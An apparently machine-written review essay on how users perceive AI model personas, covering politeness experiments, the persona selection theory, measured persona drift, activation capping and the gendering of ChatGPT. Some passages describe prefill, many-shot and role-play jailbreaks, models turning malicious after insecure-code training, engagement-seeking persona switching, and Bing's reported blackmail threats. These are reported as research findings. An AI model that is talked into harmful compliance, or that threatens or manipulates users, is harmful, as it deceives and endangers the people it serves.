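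Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly typed documents and emails, and had hardly ever seen a computer praise anything, let alone its own teaching. Some research with newer machines supports this explanation. In one study, people chatted with a social chatbot for three weeks, and rated it as less likeable and their intimacy with it as lower with each interaction. If Heyselaar is right, much of what users project onto an assistant may fade as they get used to it.

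But it is easy to call a technology novel after seeing the result. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer new, and a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 as new. Some evidence also points the other way. In a 2004 experiment that Schneider reviews, people with long experience of computers responded to a computer's flattery, while those with little experience did not.

Heyselaar raises another possible reading of the replication, that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. The table gives this some support. Both of the new ratings are close to the 5.6 that people gave when the computer asked about itself, whereas one might expect them to be near the original 4.5 if participants had stopped being polite. The spread of answers shows the same pattern. This is only weak evidence, because Dutch students in 2022 may simply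 rate computers more generously than Stanford students did. However, a smartphone version of the experiment had a similar result. Participants rated a tutor phone about equally on that phone and on another unfamiliar one, but more harshly on their own.

More seriously, the theory is hard to refute. Nass and Moon said that a machine must give off "enough" social cues, and that users must see it as the source of those cues, but they never said how many are enough. A defender can therefore blame any negative result on too few cues. Negative results may also go unpublished, since journals tend to favor positive ones.

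### Do the results carry over to language models?

One reply to Heyselaar is that the debate is no longer about desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots are still an emerging technology and transmit more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The point about cues is stronger, because many people now use a chatbot every day and the argument from novelty will soon no longer apply.

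Recent studies have found that people respond socially to language models. Karnam and colleagues found signs of anthropomorphism in users' own chats, without prompting from an experimenter. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a review of research on politeness between people and AI, reports that users judge polite systems more trustworthy even though the courtesy has no social function.

Direct comparisons suggest that people don't treat machines just as they treat other people, and neither result shows otherwise. Schneider reviews three experiments in which some participants learned that their partner was a human and others that it was a computer. Both groups responded socially, but those who believed their partner was human responded more strongly. In *One size fits all* (2026), people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task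 to suit robots. Reeves and Nass's claim that "media equal real life" is too strong, but there is still a good deal of support for the weaker claim that people respond socially to machines to some extent even when they know they are machines.

There is less evidence that each user arrives with a particular persona in mind, and the inconsistent ratings in Fadaei and colleagues' pilot are slight evidence against that claim.

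### Politeness without belief

Even a perfect replication would not show what users think of the machine. Someone who types "please" to ChatGPT may think it has feelings, or they may do it from habit or in the hope of a better answer, without attributing anything to it.

Reeves and Nass accept this and make it part of their theory. They use "anthropomorphism" more narrowly than usual, for the mistaken belief that an object is human, and they consider it rare. But this makes their results hard to use as evidence about perceived personas. Participants' denials that they were polite support the claim that the response is automatic. When participants call it ludicrous to give a computer a gender, this also suggests that they applied a stereotype to a voice without perceiving the machine as male or female.

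A defender could answer that people don't always know what they perceive. Cheng, Lam and colleagues, for example, found a gap between users' reports and their behaviour. And a user who judges that a tutor knows more about relationships is already attributing something to it, whatever the user would say about its gender. The phone-sleeve experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers asked directly about masculinity and femininity, and the colour of the sleeve changed the answers.

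The difference between behaviour and belief also matters for UNESCO's worry that abuse of female-sounding assistants affects how people treat women. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave* (2025) asks whether people really fail to distinguish artificial agents from human ones. If people do tell them apart, a user who insults an assistant may be no more likely to insult a colleague.

### What developers still choose

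If minimal cues are enough to trigger social responses, developers can't prevent those responses by removing an assistant's face or voice. The politeness experiments of the 1990s suggested that even plain text on a black-and-white screen was enough. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't remove the cues either, although *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) notes that it may change how users interpret them.

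But developers do choose some of the cues, and the programme's own experiments show that the choice matters. Nass, Moon and Green gave both voices the same facts to present. Participants brought the stereotypes, but the researchers chose which ones to trigger when they picked the voice. Developers can do the same, and where a stereotype is common, they can predict which way the average perception will move. A persona that matches no stereotype users already hold, such as a genderless voice, is harder to achieve.

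Developers also choose a system's wording, including whether it says "I". In *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, a set of lecture slides, Nass describes an experiment on this choice with a telephone auction system. Callers heard either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, and the system either used personal pronouns or avoided them. Nass concluded that people want consistency, so a system that sounds like a machine should be more careful about talking like a person.

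Even a clear cue doesn't determine what every user perceives. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite research in which people sometimes regarded assistants with female voices as neutral or as something else. They suggest that voice assistants may be acquiring a gender category of their own. If so, psychological research on how people respond to men and women will become less useful for predicting how users perceive an assistant.

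## The view that the persona is made in the conversation

ELIZA followed the same script with every user, so a user who decided that the program was afraid of her had imagined the fear herself. A language model's replies depend far more on what the user writes. Someone who expects a friend will probably write the way people write to friends, and the model may then answer like one. On this view, the user and the model make the persona together as they talk, and the user may not notice their own part in it.

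The view involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that users' expectations change how they perceive the assistant. This can happen even if the assistant's output never varies, so evidence for it equally supports the view that users bring the persona with them. The second is that users' expectations change what the model writes. Only the second claim is distinctive to this view, and researchers must examine the model's replies as well as users' ratings to test it.

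### Role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, gave an early explanation of why a model's replies might follow a user's expectations. A language model continues a text in a likely way, and in a chatbot the text consists of the developer's description of the assistant, the user's messages and the model's own replies. The most likely continuation is usually what the character would say next. At the start, that character is defined mostly by the developer's short description, but each exchange adds to the description or overrides part of it. A user can therefore lead the model, "deliberately or unwittingly", to play a part that its designers never intended.

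The roles a model can play come from its training text, which includes many novels, screenplays and interviews. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them with blackmail or claimed to love them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the love triangle is a familiar plot, so a model whose conversation starts to resemble one will begin to play the rejected lover.

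They compare the model to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied a part. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the user guesses what object the chatbot is thinking of. The chatbot never chooses an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and has it generate the solution several times, it will sometimes name a different object. Similarly, it may be undecided whether the Assistant is a mentor or a friend when a conversation begins, and the user's messages gradually rule one out.

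The comparison fits today's assistants less well, because Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before post-training. They also noted that a chatbot could write an object down in a hidden monologue and stick to it, and many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer.

### Persona selection

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, apply the idea to models after post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say the idea isn't original to them. Their version is more precise, though, and gives post-training a specific role.

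Pre-training text is by and about all sorts of people and characters, so a model learns to simulate them. After pre-training, it can continue a dialogue between a user and someone called the Assistant, but the Assistant could be almost anyone. *The Persona Selection Model* formally describes the model as implicitly holding many hypotheses about this character, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs a message with a reply, and training on it makes hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply more likely and the others less likely. After post-training, a range of Assistants is still possible, with some much more likely than others. Which one appears in a given conversation depends partly on chance and partly on the conversation itself.

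This amounts to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For a persona $p$ and a conversation $c$,

$$P(p \mid c) \propto P(c \mid p)\,P(p)$$

where $P(p)$ is the weight that post-training left on the persona, and $P(c \mid p)$ is how likely the conversation would be if the Assistant were like that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training leaves a 95% chance that the Assistant is a professional adviser and a 5% chance that it is a close friend. A user writes "you're the only one I can tell this to", which is ten times as likely in a conversation with a close friend as with an adviser. The chance that the Assistant is a close friend rises to 34%, and after a second message of this kind to 84%. If post-training had left that chance at 0.1%, the same two messages would raise it to only 9%. So on this theory a developer can make the Assistant's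 persona harder to change, but no amount of ordinary post-training fixes it completely. In real models the possibilities aren't limited to two distinct personas, and two similar messages wouldn't count as separate evidence.

The model's own replies are part of the conversation too. Marks and colleagues mention a trick for getting round safety training in which someone makes the model's reply begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Helping is then the consistent thing for the character to do. A warm reply to a lonely user could similarly make warmth more likely in the next reply.

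Most of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns training. Betley and colleagues trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States had 38 states. They trained another to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because obeying a request isn't a sign of malice. Other evidence concerns conversations. A "many-shot" jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse by including many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues also cite a finding from *The Assistant Axis* that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant.

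If the theory is right, some personas are hard to design. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, describes human-like behaviour as the default and says, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". Training the Assistant to deny having emotions could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant has emotions and hides them. A company that wants users to see its assistant as a plain tool would then have a harder job than the design view implies.

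Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters, and any apparent goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might teach the model a simple mechanism for switching characters. In their example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to try out personas until one holds the user's interest, even though none of the personas has engagement as a goal. Users would then get the character that keeps them talking, which may not be the one they expected.

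One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the idea that the model only predicts text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would get a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the model before post-training produced the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues also wonder whether the theory will hold as companies do more post-training, although they didn't notice it holding less well during 2025.

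On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* raised a more basic objection, that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed pleasant after training on such code. One of the post's authors replied that the code in the study looked deliberately sabotaged, and that nobody could have explained the opposite of the bird result. The commenter disputed the point about the code but admitted that the bird result was harder to dismiss.

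The objection is even more serious when the theory is applied to conversations. If a user confides in a model and it stays businesslike, one can say that post-training was strong, and if it becomes a confidant, one can say that the conversation was strong evidence. Without measurements of how far a given message moves a given model, the theory doesn't predict much about how the model will behave with any particular user.

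### The same chatbot with three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on users' expectations, reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). They asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives and another that it cared about the user's wellbeing. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, they warned the third group that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. The groups differed only in these descriptions, and within each group half the people used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 and half used a version of ELIZA.

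MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reported that 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) put the last figure at 24% among GPT-3 users. The averages in the paper's supplementary tables imply that only about 16 people in the whole GPT-3 half judged the chatbot manipulative. The researchers had told about 50 people in that half that it was, so 44% looks too high for them. On either figure, people were much more likely to believe a flattering description than a hostile one. Liu attributed this to warnings making people suspicious in general, including of the warning itself.

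The supplementary tables that Pataranutaporn and colleagues published also give the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Chatbot and rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3, empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| ELIZA, trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA, empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

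A one-sentence description of a GPT-3 chatbot changed its perceived trustworthiness by more than a point and also affected agreement. The standard deviation of the trust ratings was 1.35 among people who expected a caring chatbot and more than 1.9 in the other two groups. A developer who introduces an assistant as caring might get higher average trust ratings with less variation, at least for the first half hour.

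The descriptions made no clear difference to ratings of ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and his colleagues take this as a sign that expectations matter more with sophisticated AI, but ELIZA's poor performance could also explain it. Users gave ELIZA more than 6 out of 7 for often saying things that made no sense, and rated it close to the bottom of the scale for nearly everything else. A bad description could hardly lower those ratings, and a good one may not have been enough to make up for such a poor chatbot.

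These results concern how users perceived the chatbot. To see whether users' beliefs also affected its output, the researchers looked at the tone of the conversations. MIT News reported that people who believed the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively and got more positive replies, while the hostile description had the opposite effect. It also reported that the effect grew as the conversation went on. Pataranutaporn concluded that "to some extent, the AI is the AI of the beholder".

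The published numbers are less convincing. In the supplementary tables, Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped the conversations by the motive participants later said the chatbot had, rather than by the description they had heard. So some people may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly. In the GPT-3 conversations of the roughly 16 people who perceived manipulation, both sides became more negative, but only by about 0.002 points per message on a scale from −1 to 1, or at most a tenth of a point over a typical conversation. Among those who perceived a caring motive, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures of tone, but the users' messages didn't, so it's hard to argue that warmer users drew out a warmer chatbot.

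In an older experiment, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), researchers used different metaphors to describe a chatbot that was secretly operated by a person. The operator didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen. The metaphors changed people's ratings of the chatbot, but a count of different types of words found no significant difference between the conversations. People who expected a warm chatbot did talk to it for about four minutes longer. A human operator may behave more consistently than a language model would, so the experiment provides good evidence about perception but little evidence about how models respond.

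The GPT-3 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Current assistants have had far more post-training, which should make their character more stable, but they are also much better at picking up on what a user seems to want. It isn't obvious which matters more. Fadaei and colleagues used current models but varied the developer's instruction, not the user's expectation. A modern version would tell people different things about the same assistant, then have judges read only the assistant's side of each conversation without knowing what the person had been told. The answer would matter to a lot of people. *How Human is AI?* (2026), for example, cites research in which a large proportion of users were disrespectful or abusive to AI companions. If tone does affect replies, these users are talking to a different character from the one other users get.

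### Measuring drift

The best evidence about output comes from *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), which measures persona drift, the movement of a model's behaviour away from its trained Assistant character during a conversation. The paper covers three models whose internal workings are open to outsiders: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five different instructions and combined each with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model checked which replies were really in character. While a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the researchers averaged these over the replies for each role. They did the same for the model's normal replies as the Assistant. The axis is the difference between the two:

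$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average across all the roles. Any later reply then gets a score for how far its activations lie in the direction $v$. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators score high, while ghosts, bards and leviathans score low.

The score might only have described the model's behavior, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model, but when they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

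Other AI models played the user in thousands of test conversations, each up to 15 turns long. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is conscious.

Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests to edit a text and practical how-to questions kept the score high. Emotional disclosure lowered it, as did demands that the model describe its inner experience or stop hiding behind its training, and requests to write in a particular voice. These writing requests show that a low score isn't always a fault, since a user who wants a rough, ironic short story doesn't want it to sound like a consultant wrote it.

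The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from one reply to the next. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position. "Drift" is a slightly misleading word because, to a large extent, the user's messages drift and the model keeps answering in a character that suits them.

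This also means the movement can be reversed. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score dropped. When they then mixed in ordinary requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, the score rose again. By that point Qwen refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, though it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

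Part of the score probably reflects the subject rather than the character, since a reply about grief differs from a reply about code whoever gives it. But the score also predicted behaviour on unrelated subjects. The researchers had Qwen play a role in one turn and then made a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The type of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more willing to help with the harmful request.

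In longer conversations, the model's new character could suit the user alarmingly well. One simulated user told Qwen about a trauma and became more and more isolated, and Qwen eventually replied, "I will be with you forever". Another grew attached to Llama, which at first said it was there to assist and later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Something similar may happen when some people's ordinary use of a chatbot develops into a romantic relationship. However, the users in these tests were also AI models, so the results are evidence about what models write, not what people perceive. A study with human users would be needed to show that such replies change how people see the assistant.

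### Holding the Assistant in place

The researchers also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. At each step, it checks whether the model's activations $h$ have fallen below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis, and if so moves them back up to it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position on the axis. If it is above the threshold, the second term is zero and nothing changes. The researchers set the threshold near the Assistant's average and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

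The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, according to *The Assistant Axis*, or by "roughly 50%", according to Anthropic's published summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence barely fell. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped Qwen still offered support but steered the user towards other people.

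The replays reused the original user messages, but a real person might well have reacted to the different replies, perhaps by pushing harder. None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and none used hidden reasoning. Applying the method in a commercial product was still an open problem.

Capping would help a developer keep the expressed persona near the designed one, but only along one dimension. Moving along it makes a model more or less like the Assistant, which is itself a mixture of human types. Even before post-training, this dimension is associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The three models also had different default characters. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. So even if a capped model never drifts, one user may take it for a therapist and another for a consultant.

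### Memory and custom instructions

The discussion so far covers a single conversation, after which the model would start afresh, but many assistants now carry information over to the next one. Custom instructions are requests that the user writes once and the product adds to each new conversation. Memory features save facts or draw on earlier chats, and generally work by adding text to the model's input.

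In its formal statement of persona selection, *The Persona Selection Model* treats earlier conversation as information that continues to shift the Assistant. On this account, a user who saves the instruction "your name is Leo, talk to me like an older brother" makes Leo more likely from the start of every chat. Memory could have the same effect without an instruction. In the invented example above, the friend's probability rose from 5% to 84% after two confiding messages. If the product saves these messages and supplies them again the next day, the new conversation starts at 84%.

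The effect may be weaker in practice. *The Assistant Axis* discusses work by Li and colleagues, who found that a persona set in a system prompt fades considerably within a few turns, because the model pays less attention to the prompt as the conversation gets longer. Leo might therefore sound most brotherly in the first few replies, less so as a long evening goes on, and brotherly again the next morning. The latest message also has a strong influence, so if the user asks for a spreadsheet formula, the reply may sound like any other assistant's, whatever is in the memory.

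Neither finding comes from a test of memory or custom instructions as people use them, so this is mostly theory. It wouldn't be difficult to test. Researchers could send the model the same new message with and without a consenting user's saved memories and custom instructions, then have strangers rate the character of each reply to measure how the output changes. If the users also rated the replies, without knowing which were which, the difference between their ratings and the strangers' would give some idea of how much the users were projecting.

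If saved material does have a lasting effect, each user would get a more consistent persona over time, but different users would get different ones. A user who chose ChatGPT's Cynical style knows why it is cynical, but someone whose confessions were saved to memory may just think that this is what ChatGPT is like. Developers have some control because they decide what the product saves. A memory that the user is allergic to nuts is useful with any persona, whereas a record of how the user and the assistant talk to each other is much more likely to bring back the friend persona.

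## Gender when designers leave it out

Gender is a good test of the three views because developers often don't give a text assistant one. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) reports that in 2023 both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered questions about their gender with "I do not have a gender". If design decides what users perceive, most users should agree that the assistant has no gender. If users bring the persona with them, they should perceive much the same gender in every task. If the conversation produces the persona, the gender users perceive should change with the subject.

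None of these predictions does very well alone. Most people say ChatGPT has no gender if a survey lets them. They usually say "male" if it doesn't, but "female" if they have just watched ChatGPT comfort someone.

### The male default

Psycholinguists were studying the male default long before chatbots could hold a conversation. People guess a new character's gender almost automatically, even when gender doesn't matter to the story. Readers slow down when a sentence calls an engineer "she" or a nurse "he", which suggests that they had already guessed the gender and had to correct themselves. When neither the story nor the character's name indicates gender, about three-quarters of readers assume the character is male.

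Beliefs about who holds a job don't fully explain which pronoun people use. In one experiment, people estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but when others continued a story about a baker, they wrote "she" only about 30% of the time. During the 2016 American election campaign, people gave Hillary Clinton a 50–60% chance of winning, yet only about 10% of those who completed a sentence about the next president used "she", while about half used "they".

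Some of the bias therefore seems to be in people's choice of words rather than their beliefs. In an older experiment, people writing about someone such as a pedestrian imagined a man twice as often as a woman, but were two and a half times as likely to use a masculine name. A user who types "he" about ChatGPT may similarly have no particular man in mind.

First names can weaken the male default. In another experiment, 457 Americans completed short stories about a character introduced as, for example, "Jordan", "Jordan Smith" or just "Smith". When the character had only a surname, participants wrote "he" about ten times as often as "she", partly because English speakers refer to men by surname more often than they do women. When the character had a first name, participants used the two pronouns nearly equally overall, across names that ranged from clearly masculine to clearly feminine. But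 "she" tended to overtake "he" only once a name leaned somewhat feminine, so participants still wrote "he" more often for fully ambiguous names.

The default also extends to objects. Wong and Kim cite research by Wardle and colleagues on the faces that people see in things like electrical outlets and kettles. These faces have no sex, but people mostly see them as male.

Unlike a chatbot, though, a baker of unstated gender does have a gender, so readers who picture the baker at all have to guess. Users can reasonably say that ChatGPT doesn't have one, and someone with a slight tendency to think of it as male may never have to act on that tendency.

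### A car called Miuu

Ashley Martin of Stanford and Malia Mason of Columbia asked people how attached they felt to male, female and genderless versions of a voice assistant and a self-driving car. The car's name, Miuu, was meant to sound neutral, but participants still assumed the car was a "he" or a "she". Martin told Reese, "Even if I took away gendered information, people still use gender".

This is evidence that people gender machines, but not that they treat them as male. The way people gender cars may also not carry over to chatbots, because people called cars and ships "she" long before these machines had voices.

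Martin and Mason also found a commercial reason for companies not to try very hard to make their products genderless. People felt more attached to the gendered products and were less likely to want a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one. They also described the assistants in stereotyped terms, saying that the male ones "got things done" and the female ones were "helpful".

### Asking people about ChatGPT

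The gender people assign to ChatGPT depends a great deal on how the question is asked. Wong and Kim ran five studies with 1,552 people in total, and the difference between their forced-choice and three-option questions is the most extreme example. Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* (2025) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults. Aumais collected 588 answers for *What gender do you associate with ChatGPT?* in January 2024, mainly through social media, including Reddit forums for ChatGPT users.

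| Survey | Question | No gender | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kim, forced choice | Male or female? | not offered | 75% | 25% |
| Wong and Kim, three options | Male, neutral or female? | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Wong and Kim, naming | Give it a human name, then say which gender the name suggests | 15% | 69% | 17% |
| Aumais | What gender do you associate to ChatGPT? (seven-point scale) | 42% | 40% | 18% |
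| Verasight | Which gender, if any, do you believe it has? | 82% | 5% | 7% |

The naming figures include all participants, so the share of male names is lower than the 81% among names that people assigned to a gender. The remaining people in Verasight's survey gave another gender or some other answer.

Much of the gap between 82% and 42% is probably because Verasight asked what people believe, while Aumais asked what they associate. People can associate an assistant with a gender without believing it has one. Aumais's scale also included "leaning male", an easy answer for anyone with only a faint association. And people who choose to fill in an online form about ChatGPT's gender are probably more likely than most to have a view on it.

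Wong and Kim's forced-choice result suggests that many people default to male even if they would call ChatGPT neutral when given the option. Suppose that, as in the three-option study, 7% of participants thought of ChatGPT as male and the other 93% would have said "neutral" if they could. To reach 75% overall, about 73% of the neutral group must have picked male, well above the 50% that guessing would produce. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different videos.

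Wong and Kim also pooled all their studies and estimated that 74% of people perceive ChatGPT as male. But they excluded neutral answers, as they had planned, so the estimate covers only people who leaned one way or the other. For the three-option question, this exclusion left about seven people. On a seven-point scale in the same study, the average was only a tenth of a point to the male side of the midpoint.

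Verasight's survey doesn't show a male default. Slightly more people said female than male, though the difference is too small to mean much. Perhaps people with only a faint male association chose "no gender", leaving those with a more definite reason for their answer, such as a voice. Aumais's survey weakly supports this. Among respondents who perceived a gender, 65% of those who had used ChatGPT with a female voice thought of it as female, compared with 31% of those who hadn't used a voice. All those who had used a male voice thought of it as male. One respondent considered ChatGPT male in writing and female in speech. Only 18% of respondents had used either voice, so the voice groups were small.

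The product has also changed since 2023. A male default measured when ChatGPT was new and known mostly for homework and code may no longer hold when people use it for other things.

### What the assistant is doing

In their last study, Wong and Kim tested whether the male default depends on what ChatGPT is doing. They showed each of 300 people one of two videos, in which ChatGPT either summarised a text or gave a user emotional support. People who saw the summary leaned towards seeing ChatGPT as male, as in the earlier studies. Only 31% of those who saw the emotional support leaned that way.

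The paper describes its eight-point rating scale as running from "definitely female" at 1 to "definitely male" at 8, but it treats averages below the midpoint as male. The labels are probably reversed in the write-up. Otherwise, people who used this scale in the first study would have leaned female, while people who chose between two words leaned strongly male. It is safer not to interpret the averages, but the size of the difference between the two videos doesn't depend on the scale's direction. The difference was moderate, at 0.56 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the emotional-support video would give a more feminine rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the other video about 65% of the time.

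Wong and Kim attribute the reversal to the stereotype that men are competent and women are warm. On this account, users assign ChatGPT a gender based on the task rather than starting with a fixed one. They contrast this with research on illusory faces, which suggests that people generally see ambiguous things as male but doesn't predict when this should reverse. They also suggest that ChatGPT may seem male because men wrote most of its training text. That could be extended to explain the reversal if women wrote more of the comforting text, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

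The videos changed the assistant's task and its writing style together, since an assistant that comforts someone writes differently from one that summarises an article. Lai and Tang's interviews don't separate the two either. A 27-year-old lawyer who turned to a chatbot in a moment of distress found its replies so "gentle and inclusive" that he imagined an older female psychologist. Participants often mentioned supportive phrases such as "you've already done a great job". The lawyer might not have imagined the same woman if the chatbot had given him a numbered list of coping strategies.

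Other research suggests that both task and wording matter. According to Fadaei and colleagues, Han and colleagues (2025) found that people assumed gender-neutral chatbots were male by default, on both explicit and implicit measures, but that the occupation a chatbot appeared in could change this. They also cite Wang and colleagues, in an article dated 2027, who found that the context of an interaction influences the gender users attribute. Duan, McNeese and Li (2025) found that removing gender from an AI only partly reduced stereotyping, and that apologies, politeness and tentative phrasing brought it back. If so, a company could follow UNESCO's advice to drop the female voice and still prompt much the same stereotyping through the assistant's apologies.

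Stereotypes about tasks vary from person to person. One Reddit user told Aumais that they assumed ChatGPT was a woman when it answered the question and a man when it seemed not to have read the prompt. Another thought of it as female because they preferred talking to women, especially about emotional matters, so they were choosing a gender to suit the task rather than inferring one from the assistant's behaviour.

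### Turning gender up and down

Fadaei and colleagues' experiment is the most useful evidence on style because the researchers varied the instruction separately from the subject of the chat. Their 1,060 participants had 5,264 usable chats in October 2026. Messages could be up to 200 characters long, and a typical chat had about five exchanges. Participants knew from the start that they had to judge the AI's gender, but they weren't allowed to ask the AI about it directly.

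The full results show more than the averages at the two ends:

| Instruction to the model | Mean rating (0–6) | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 2 |
| 3, neither | 2.73 | 3 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 3 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 5 |

Users' mean rating rose by 2.51 points in total, about 42% of the prompted range, but the steps were very uneven. Changing the instruction from "neither" to "slightly feminine" raised the mean by 0.79, almost a third of the total, whereas changing it from "moderately masculine" to "very masculine" lowered the mean by only 0.22.

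The medians differ even more between the two sides. All three masculine instructions had a median of 2, or "slightly masculine", so asking for more masculinity didn't change it. On the feminine side, the median rose from 3 to 5. The mean for "very feminine" was lower than its median because a minority of people, including the participant who was reminded of her husband or brother, gave quite low ratings.

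The transcripts suggest a reason for this. Models given a feminine instruction wrote longer messages and used words such as "aww", "sweetie" and "darling", while those given a masculine instruction mostly wrote shorter, more direct messages. A model can keep adding words like "darling", but a short text message can only get so much more direct, and plenty of people of any gender write that way. This pattern fits well with the idea that masculinity is an "unmarked norm", which Fadaei and colleagues mention as a possible reading but didn't test.

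The 42% doesn't measure how well the models followed their instructions, because a prompt label isn't an objective benchmark. To reach 0 on the scale, a model might have had to write in an exaggerated, stereotyped style. Some participants also recognised the cue but resisted using it. One treated football as a masculine cue and then added, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". Ratings near the middle can therefore come from a mild style, disagreement between participants or reluctance to stereotype, and the averages can't separate these.

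The masculine lean was clearest around the middle of the table, where the instruction gave the least direction. It wasn't a constant shift across the whole scale, because the two extremes were almost equally far from the midpoint, at 1.24 points below and 1.27 above. On a straight line between the results for "neither" and "slightly feminine", the mean reaches the midpoint of 3 about a third of the way towards "slightly feminine". A developer who wants users to perceive no gender would apparently have to ask for something a little feminine to get a neutral average. Similarly, in the experiment with first names, a name had to lean somewhat feminine before people wrote "she" more often than "he".

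The neutral instruction produced a small lean, with a mean of 2.73. Across 737 chats, a lean of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only about a fifth of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the median was exactly 3, so nobody could detect it from a single conversation.

Fadaei and colleagues point out that 2.73 isn't an unprompted baseline, because they explicitly asked the models for a neutral style. They also told the models to chat like a real person and to avoid bullet points, formal language and structured answers. One of Lai and Tang's interviewees associated those three features with a "science/engineering guy", so a standard assistant, which uses them a lot, might well seem more masculine than the models in this experiment. But users who ask it for help with a spreadsheet may not think about its gender at all, whereas these participants had to.

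The same instruction also produced different personas in different models. Under masculine instructions, participants generally rated GPT-5.5 as less masculine than the other models, and towards the feminine end of the instructions, they generally rated Mistral Medium 3.5 as the most feminine. One participant described a "very masculine" Mistral partner as a "gym bro", and another described a "moderately feminine" Claude as "like a teen girl". Mistral's chats averaged about seven exchanges, compared with about five for the other two, so participants had more text to judge. A firm that builds on someone else's model could change its assistant's perceived gender by switching suppliers, even if it kept the same prompt.

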